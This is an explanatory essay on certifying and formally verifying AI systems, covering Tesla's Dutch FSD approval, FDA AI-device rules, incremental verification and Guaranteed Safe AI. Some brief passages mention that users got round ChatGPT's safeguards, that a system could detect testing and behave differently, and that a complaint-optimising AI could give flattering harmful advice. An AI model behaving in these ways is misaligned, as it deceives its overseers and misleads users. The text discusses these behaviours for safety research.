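Tesla began the approval process in November 2024 with a letter that linked to its own safety report, according to *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (NL Times, 2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. The company claimed that FSD was up to 10 times safer than human drivers. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted called the figures misleading marketing, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

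The researchers objected that Tesla had counted only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag in its own cars, but compared them with American statistics that include milder crashes. If one crash in five sets off an airbag, this alone would make an equally safe car look five times safer. Tesla had also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older and has fewer safety features. The claim that the system could have saved 32,000 lives assumed that Teslas using it would replace every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles.

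The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that the figures were open to question but had "played no part in the RDW's positive assessment". He refused to pause the approval. The RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data. It said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also tested the system independently (NL Times, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*, 2026).

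The researchers and RDW could both be right. The disputed claims compare Teslas with the average American car, whereas RDW describes a comparison between new Teslas in Europe. RDW's comparison avoids setting new cars against older ones and, if it counted the same kinds of crash in both groups, avoids mixing crashes of different severity. But outsiders can't check this, because RDW has not published the data. RDW says it is limited in what it can disclose because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. Karremans said he would consider sharing RDW's research with parliament.

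### The safety council's questions

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) and RDW's published statements overlap only in part:

| ETSC's question | What RDW has published |
|---|---|
| Does the system add any safety beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires? | A description of the comparison with the newest Teslas, but no results |
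| How well does the monitoring work, for example when a driver is holding a phone? | A statement that monitoring is continuous and strict, but no measurements |
| Did RDW test the system in other countries and at night? | References to European data, varied roads and extreme weather, but no list of countries and nothing specific on night driving |
| How did RDW address the American investigations of FSD? | A statement that the American and European versions are not comparable |
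| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | Nothing specific, though it analyses data from cars in use |
| How does RDW monitor the system after approval? | A requirement that Tesla report monthly instead of yearly |

RDW's answer about the American version also limits Tesla's case. If the two versions aren't comparable, both the investigations in the United States and the North American collision rates Tesla relies on are weak evidence about the European system.

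ETSC objects most strongly to RDW's statement that correct use of the system "makes a positive contribution to road safety". It cites American research that found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. However, Article 39 requires equivalent safety, not an improvement, so doubts about the benefit don't show that the approval was unlawful. RDW publicly claimed more than the article requires. It has since softened a related claim, from "safer" than other driver assistance systems in April to "at least as safe" in June.

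### The changes of November 2026

Drivers could originally set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In September, *Tesla 'FSD' sped in 55% of Brussels 30 km/h zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the system broke the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones where a Belgian safety group tested it, with an average speed of 44 km/h.

On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved Tesla's request to cap the margin above the speed limit at 10 per cent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 30 km/h zone, this lowers the highest permitted setting from 45 km/h to 33 km/h. The margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*). RDW concluded that the changes would not harm the system's performance and that the existing approval did not need to be amended. On 16 November, *Fini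 les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reported that drivers must also hold the wheel above 130 km/h.

Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The name matters for safety because the approval relies on drivers knowing that they must supervise. Germany had made its support for EU-wide approval conditional on both the new name and the 10 per cent limit.

An EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. By late November, 12 countries with about 29 per cent of the population had approved Tesla's assisted-driving system nationally, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). These approvals do not represent 12 independent assessments, because Slovenia recognised the Dutch approval without testing the system itself,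 according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*.

The committee's draft agenda for 15 December 2026 lists the Dutch request "with possible vote". In early December, however, the European Commission confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before an EU-wide approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). RDW said in late November that no incident since April had required it to intervene (TecStudio, *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla*, 2026).

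The vote could also affect other manufacturers. If the committee authorises the system, the Commission must start adapting the rules, in this case by proposing changes to UN Regulation 171. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee would in effect be making policy in private, with no formal opportunity for outside organisations to comment.

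### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers don't need an authority's approval before they sell a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards, and the authority checks afterwards. In the terms used here, this self-certification is a declaration, not a certification.

FSD has therefore built up far more experience on American roads than on European ones, and American authorities investigate problems once they appear. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, is investigating whether FSD runs red lights and whether it fails to warn drivers when glare or other conditions impair its cameras. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in March 2026 that overreliance on driver assistance had contributed to two fatal crashes involving a different system, Ford's BlueCruise.

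European authorities can stop an unsafe system before customers use it, whereas American authorities may have to wait for evidence from the road. But ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* points out that Europe has no equivalent of the American accident investigator. A European approval therefore depends heavily on the quality of the initial assessment and on the manufacturer's reports to the authority.

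### Assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on declarations for many systems. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. Providers of systems for those uses, meaning the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Cars and aircraft stay under their own approval laws, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

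Providers must complete a conformity assessment before they put a high-risk system on the market. Who carries it out depends on the use:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
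| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent assessor that a member state has designated for this work. It examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can ask for access to the training data. A provider that assesses itself checks its own quality management, documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Recruitment software can therefore carry a CE mark without anyone outside the company having examined it.

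European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. These standards matter because the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness without giving a figure. The Act also requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risks are acceptable. Neither requirement calls for a formal proof, and a provider could not formally prove that a risk is acceptable without first deciding how much risk to accept.

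Work on these standards took longer than planned, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What an auditor checks

Audit catalogues show more concretely what an independent assessment involves. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), written for the testing company TÜV Austria with the Johannes Kepler University Linz, presents a catalogue covering secure software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. It was designed for low-risk applications of supervised learning, so it would not be enough for a car.

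An auditor working through these subjects for the hypothetical brake's detector could ask who defined "pedestrian", whether the labels follow that definition, and whether any test images also appear in the training data. The auditor could then rerun the test and compare the result with the supplier's reported score. These checks would reveal a missing group of pedestrians or a leaked test set, which a proof of local robustness would not.

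The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a catalogue for government systems, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. They warn that developers often concentrate on a single numerical score and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. People who commission a system may also explain their needs poorly to the developers, and organisations without their own experts may buy systems that they don't understand well enough to operate or maintain. Most of these faults arise in the organisation around the network, so a verifier that analyses only the network can't find them.

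### Judgement and secrecy

A proof could have settled part of the argument about FSD Supervised. Engineers could try to prove that the car never drives more than 10 per cent above the speed limit it has detected. But if the camera reads a 30 km/h sign as 50, the car can drive at 55 km/h without violating the property. Engineers would still need test results for sign recognition, and the authority would have to decide how many misread signs to accept.

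RDW also had to judge larger questions involving people, including whether drivers would keep watching the road, whether a benefit on motorways could outweigh a new risk in cities, and which cars to use for comparison. An authority that waited for a proof covering all this would never approve the system. It would probably have to reject conventional driver assistance too, since that also relies on an attentive human.

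This flexibility is a problem when the evidence is secret. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that the system contributes positively to road safety. RDW may have strong evidence, but other researchers can't check it for mistakes without seeing the data. Any mistake would also affect the countries that recognise RDW's approval without doing their own tests.

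A formal proof would not automatically solve this problem. To check a proof about Tesla's network, outsiders would need the network, which the company is unlikely to publish. RDW could disclose more without revealing the weights or source code: the test scenarios and pass marks, its definition of a relevant incident, and the distance and number of collisions in each comparison group. Researchers could then calculate how uncertain the comparison is and judge whether it supports the claim of equivalent safety.

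## What happens to a proof or a certificate when the system changes?

Almost seven months after RDW approved FSD Supervised, it accepted changes to the system and decided that the existing approval still applied. A decision like that cannot extend a proof, because a proof covers only one exact set of weights, one property, and one list of assumptions about the inputs, the surroundings and the arithmetic. If a single weight changes, the proof is still correct for the old network but does not cover the new one.

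A certificate covers an approved configuration of a system for an intended use, and the manufacturer usually has continuing duties under it, such as reporting accidents. The certifier and the manufacturer can agree in advance which changes the certificate will still cover. Both a proof and a certificate can also lose their value when the world around the system changes, even if the system stays the same.

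### New weights

Engineers change a network's weights when they train it on new data, repair an error or quantise it (store the weights with fewer digits so that the network can run on a smaller chip). The simplest response is to rerun the verifier from the beginning. Incremental verification saves some time by reusing parts of the earlier proof.

For example, branch and bound proved that y never exceeds 2.5 in the earlier network with two hidden units, y = h₁ + h₂, by calculating five bounds: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second. Only three of the five closed a case. If retraining changes the output to y = 1.1h₁ + h₂, the verifier can go straight to those three cases and calculate new bounds. The highest is 2.2, so the property still holds. This is sound because the three cases still cover every input and each bound uses the new weights. If retraining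 had instead produced y = 1.3h₁ + h₂, the property would be false, because y reaches 2.6 when both inputs are 1.

If only the last layer changes, and only slightly, the verifier doesn't even need new bounds. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that the old cases still settle the property if the change in the last layer's weights, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is at most

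> δ = m / (‖C‖ · η).

Here m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, C contains the coefficients of the property, and η is the greatest length of the vector entering the last layer. In the example, m is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, C is 1, and the vector (h₁, h₂) has a length of at most 2, so δ is 0.25. The change of 0.1 is within this limit, but the change of 0.3 exceeds it.

Their tool, IVAN, handles changes throughout the network. It stores the tree of splits from the old proof, removes those that barely tightened the bounds, and favours those that tightened them most. The researchers compared it with verifying from scratch. In this table of speed-ups, a figure below 1 means that reuse made verification slower:

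| Network | Quantised to 16 bits | Quantised to 8 bits | Random 2% change to every weight | Random 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 512 units | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 0.87 |
| Digits, 9,508 units | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,852 units | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,244 units | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 6,756 units | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Collision avoidance, 300 units | 9.5 | 3.1 | Not reported | Not reported |

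IVAN saves the most time on hard problems. In the best case, it cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28, which reduced the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speedup. Easy problems took slightly longer than before. After a random 10 per cent change, the old splits suited the new network so badly that reusing them slowed verification on four of the five image classifiers. Incremental verification is therefore more useful for quantisation and minor repairs than for thorough retraining, though these experiments cover only small networks.

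A certifier can reuse some earlier work too. The hazard assessment, the labelling rules and the review of the ordinary code remain valid if retraining didn't affect them, but the old test results don't apply to the new network.

### The same weights in a new setting

Suppose the supplier of the emergency brake wants to sell it, unchanged, for speeds of up to 50 km/h instead of 40. At 50 km/h, the car needs almost 21 metres to stop instead of 14. If a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the detector has only 0.3 seconds to react. At ten images a second, it can miss the pedestrian in only two images, compared with eight at 40 km/h. Every proof about the detector's outputs is still true, but engineers must redo the argument that those outputs keep the pedestrian safe. The certificate doesn't cover the new speeds.

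If a system's inputs change, the old proof still covers any that lie within the old set X, so the verifier has to check only those outside it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reuse earlier work when the network stays the same but the property or the input region changes. The verifier records combinations of ReLU pieces that it has ruled out and skips them in later checks. This is safe when the input region shrinks, but not necessarily when it grows. A combination that allows no violation when pixels change by up to 8/255 also allows none at 2/255, but one ruled out only at 2/255 may allow a violation at 8/255.

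### A fixed network in a changing world

Conditions can also change without anyone deciding to use the system differently. Suppose a hospital uses a network that detects 90 per cent of patients with a disease and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of those without it. If 10 per cent of the patients have the disease, two thirds of the alarms are correct. If the hospital starts examining healthier people and the share with the disease falls to 1 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the alarms are correct. The network still gives the same output for the same input, and any proof about it still holds, but doctors may begin to ignore its alarms.

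Engineers call changes of this kind drift. A new scanner could cause a worse form of drift by producing images that the network often misreads. A runtime monitor can check some of a proof's assumptions, such as the range of image brightness, and hospital staff can compare recent images with the training data. Both checks can be done without knowing the correct diagnoses, but they don't show whether the network's answers are still right.

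Staff need confirmed cases to measure the detection rate. Suppose it falls from 90 to 80 per cent. The hospital would need roughly 75 patients with the disease for a single check to have about an 80 per cent chance of revealing the fall, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A department with 20 such patients a month would need about four months, and one with two a month would need about three years.

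### How the FDA authorises AI devices

Medical devices are a good test of how certification copes with change, because many are already in use and their makers want to keep improving them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises them by three main routes:

- Under the 510(k) route, the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate.
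- The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective.
- Premarket approval (PMA) is the most demanding route and applies to the devices with the highest risk.

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), and about three quarters were for radiology. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, as Mesko (2026) explains in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

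A 510(k) clearance doesn't require a prospective study, which enrols patients and follows their outcomes. A maker may instead test the network on stored images. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warns that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the predicate may have had little clinical testing.

Lunde searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 had links to a registered prospective trial, 12 had posted results, and three had studies of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The search may have missed trials registered in other countries. Some devices, such as software that only measures an organ faster than a person could, don't need a trial of this kind. But most of these devices have no public evidence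 from such trials on whether patients do better.

### Evidence and recalls

Two studies examined whether devices with weaker evidence have more problems later. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for devices with one.

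The difference shrinks when the researchers account for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 4.9 per cent without a clinical study (uncertainty range 1.6 to 16.8 per cent) and 3.7 per cent with one (1.2 to 12.7 per cent). These ranges largely overlap. The type of product mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1 per cent of standalone software.

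*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link. The study matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Of these, 43 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

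These studies don't show that better trials would have prevented the recalls. They cover many of the same devices, and a company that tests carefully may also design carefully. We also can't infer much about the quality of a device's clinical study from its existence alone. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same 903 devices as Ren and colleagues, found design details for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices that had a clinical study. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, since a faulty device may stay in use for years if nobody checks its answers.

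Devices are also recalled for reasons that a proof doesn't cover. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 of the 182 recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, concerned how people used them, including in ways the manufacturer hadn't expected.

### Changes approved in advance

A maker normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is a heavy burden for a network that could improve with every new batch of data. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts:

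- a description of the specific changes, including how often the maker will make them and whether every device will receive them;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with pass marks fixed in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes and of how the maker will limit the risks.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. Once it has authorised a plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission, provided it follows the protocol. The 2024 version gives hypothetical examples:

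| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | A claim that the device can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion analysis for doctors | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
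| Recommended ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding-tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the ventilator example, the maker needs a new submission because it didn't test the new network in the agreed way, even though the plan includes the change and the network may be better.

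In the intensive-care example, the maker must compare each new version's sensitivity with that of the original device, which prevents a gradual decline. If each version only had to come within 1 percentage point of the one before, ten updates could all pass and together lower the sensitivity from 90 to 80 per cent. Another company that uses the device as a predicate must likewise compare its product with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

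Although the guidance isn't binding, makers must follow an authorised plan. If a maker departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order. The FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether each update made under the plan was adequate. It relies on the maker's quality system and records, so a weakness in the protocol could affect every later version.

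Good monitoring could reveal such a weakness. Under the guidance, the maker should explain how it will track harm after each update, detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and return to an earlier version if necessary. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

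### Systems that keep learning

Regulators usually require frozen weights, as EASA does in aviation, mainly because tests and proofs apply to a particular version of a model. If 500 hospitals each had a copy that learned from local patients, there would soon be 500 different networks, none identical to the one the regulator assessed. Updates under a change control plan normally replace one frozen version with another.

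A network that keeps learning while in use can also reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose doctors usually follow the network's advice, and it is trained on their decisions as if they were always correct. When it misses a disease and the doctor agrees, the case becomes a training example that makes it more likely to miss the disease again. If the maker instead collects the data and retrains the network, the maker can check the labels first.

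The FDA says it will consider plans in which software changes the model automatically, without human review. It suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for these updates and discuss them with the agency early.

To prove that such a system stays safe, engineers would have to verify the rule that updates the weights. Let W be a set of permitted weights. They would need to show three things:

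1. The initial weights are in W.
2. Whenever the current weights are in W, the update rule produces new weights that are also in W, whatever data arrive.
3. The property holds for every network whose weights are in W.

The property then holds after any number of updates. Engineers can enforce the second condition with a short program that rejects any update outside W.

The third condition is the difficult one. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses interval neural networks, in which each weight is a range instead of a single number. In the example with two hidden units, if the two output weights vary between 0.75 and 1.25 while the other weights stay fixed, y is never more than 1.25 · 2 = 2.5, because h₁ + h₂ is never more than 2. The output weights could keep changing within this range without violating the property.

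Wider ranges leave more room for learning but loosen the bounds, and this loosening grows quickly with depth. In a chain of ten layers that each multiply their input by a weight of 1, if every weight can vary by 10 per cent, the output can grow to 2.6 times its original size or shrink to about a third. For a deep network with millions of weights, engineers might have to make the ranges so narrow that the network could hardly learn anything.

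Even with such a proof, the small network could become worse at its task while keeping y below 2.5. Engineers need newly labelled data after each update to check whether it has, just as the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to detect drift. If the system has to wait for those data before it adopts an update, it no longer learns continuously and works much like a device with a change control plan.

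## Can general-purpose AI models be verified or certified?

Each medical device in the previous section has a stated purpose, such as checking the position of a feeding tube on an X-ray, so a regulator can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, since the same language model can explain a contract, write a program or, as an agent connected to other software, book and pay for a flight.

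This makes all three inputs of a verifier harder to supply. The system, S, is enormous. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. The environment, E, has no clear limits, because users can type anything. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, reads text as tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens. And nobody has a formula for the property, Φ, that an answer is helpful and harmless. For the emergency brake, engineers could avoid defining "pedestrian" by specifying how the car must behave. A chatbot's effects depend on what users do with its answers, so engineers have no comparable physical quantity, such as the car's position, to measure instead.

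### What researchers have proved about language models

Existing results cover small models or very narrow properties. The sentence classifiers in the verification competition have about 4,000 parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* checked whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. With the more cautious of its two settings, it confirmed this for 20 of 50 samples, but even that setting relied on experiments instead of a proof.

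That property is far from what users care about. It concerns a single token, while a page of text has several hundred, and it doesn't show that the model would answer a reworded question the same way.

Engineers can prove more when the property doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort claims, and an ordinary program lets the model choose only between "approve" and "refer". A short proof about that program shows that the system never outputs anything else, however large the model is, but it doesn't show that the system approves the right claims.

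Another approach is to replace the network with code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analysed the network and produced a Python program that does the same job. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. The proof covers only the extracted algorithm, so the network could still make mistakes. The speaker calls this a toy example, and it was an unusually favourable one because everyone agrees on what correct addition is.

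### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose verifying a system's effects on the world, even if the AI inside it remains a black box. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
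- A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose an AI decides which power plants a town should keep running for the next hour. In the world model, demand is at most 100 megawatts and at most one plant fails. The specification requires the remaining plants to cover demand. If the AI proposes plants of 60, 50 and 40 megawatts, the verifier subtracts the largest, finds that only 90 megawatts remain, and rejects the plan. If the AI adds a 20-megawatt plant, 110 megawatts remain and the verifier accepts the plan. The verifier never has to examine the AI itself. But if a storm stops two plants at once, the guarantee no longer applies.

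Dalrymple and colleagues want this kind of guarantee for much more powerful systems because they consider tests insufficient. Testers had examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A system could also detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards.

Each component can be more or less rigorous. The paper ranks the options on numbered scales, from which these are examples:

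| Component | Low on the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | No model, because the property must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges rate the system by intuition | A logical formula in which neural networks define some of the concepts | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
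| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The strength of the guarantee depends on the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that satisfies the specification in the model for n steps will satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a world model has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the chance that it has made no errors is 99 per cent after ten steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. An agent that works unattended for a long time therefore needs a far more accurate world model than one whose plans a verifier checks every few minutes.

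Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot's advice is a hard case. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the user and the world. Engineers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. They could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But an AI that optimises for fewer complaints might learn to give flattering advice that nobody complains about, even when it is harmful.

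### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false theorem, and a simple machine can check a proof with little computation. They therefore want powerful computers to run only "proof-carrying code", which comes with a proof that it meets the required specification.

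Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same idea to physical equipment. If terrorists tried to use AI to design and spread a virus, the data centre would not run an uncertified program, the DNA synthesis machine would not make the virus without a proof of safety, and the drones would not fly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the proven systems will generally not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would instead help to discover algorithms, write the code and find the proofs.

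Proponents of computers that accept only programs proven safe compare this scheme to the approval of medicines, in which a company must show government experts that a drug meets safety standards. But drug regulators rely on patient trials and expert judgement, and they approve drugs whose effects nobody could derive mathematically. A computer that requires proof would reject every program whose safety is supported only by such evidence.

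### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

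Dickson then considers a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. To predict precisely what a new virus does to people, scientists would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Scientists would also need data about the body's initial state. A team at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

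Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a world model can be safe without being precise (*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, 2025). It can allow for more possibilities than will occur, as long as it leaves out none that matter. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. The same reasoning makes interval bounds sound for a neural network, and it greatly reduces the data that engineers need.

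For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus through the outer membrane of a human cell. If none can, the virus can't infect people, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The method is cautious enough that it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biology required is still far beyond the state of the art. The membrane check also misses other routes to harm, such as Dickson's example of someone inserting a sequence directly into human DNA.

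Omohundro offers a more practical answer in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and engineers would then only have to prove that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. That is a precise statement about a machine, and it could be provable. The board would still make the biological judgement and could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

A physical theory may also turn out to be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are reliable within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. Goertzel's objection therefore seems less serious than Dickson's, since engineers are much more likely to leave out an important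 fact about people or biology than to rely on physics that later proves wrong within those limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because a safety proof has to cover every course of events that could cause harm, while an attacker needs to predict only one well enough to succeed. The AI's predictions might also be accurate but impossible for people to audit.

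Finally, Dickson asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them, or the chatbot they are using online. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. Users would then have to trust the hardware and whoever inspected it.

The two sides disagree less about chatbots than it appears. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open a domain, and says it isn't meant to provide guarantees about large AI models themselves. It is better suited to well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates cite these closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme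 "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

### ARIA changes course

The largest attempt at such a demonstration is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), first led by Dalrymple and now directed by Ammann. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

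The programme has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled a project to develop specialised AI for the verification work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. It also cancelled a planned second phase of projects that would have controlled physical systems. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

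Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity and aims to help AI agents produce verified software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

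ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure of the mathematics, so they don't prove Dickson right. But Dickson predicted that formal verification would remain most useful for software, and the programme's first applications are now in software. A verified firewall could stop an AI from breaking into a power station, but it would give no guarantee about what the AI does elsewhere.

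### Checking the answer instead of the model

When a task has a formal statement, people can leave the model unverified and check its answer. The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, and fits on one line:

> if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

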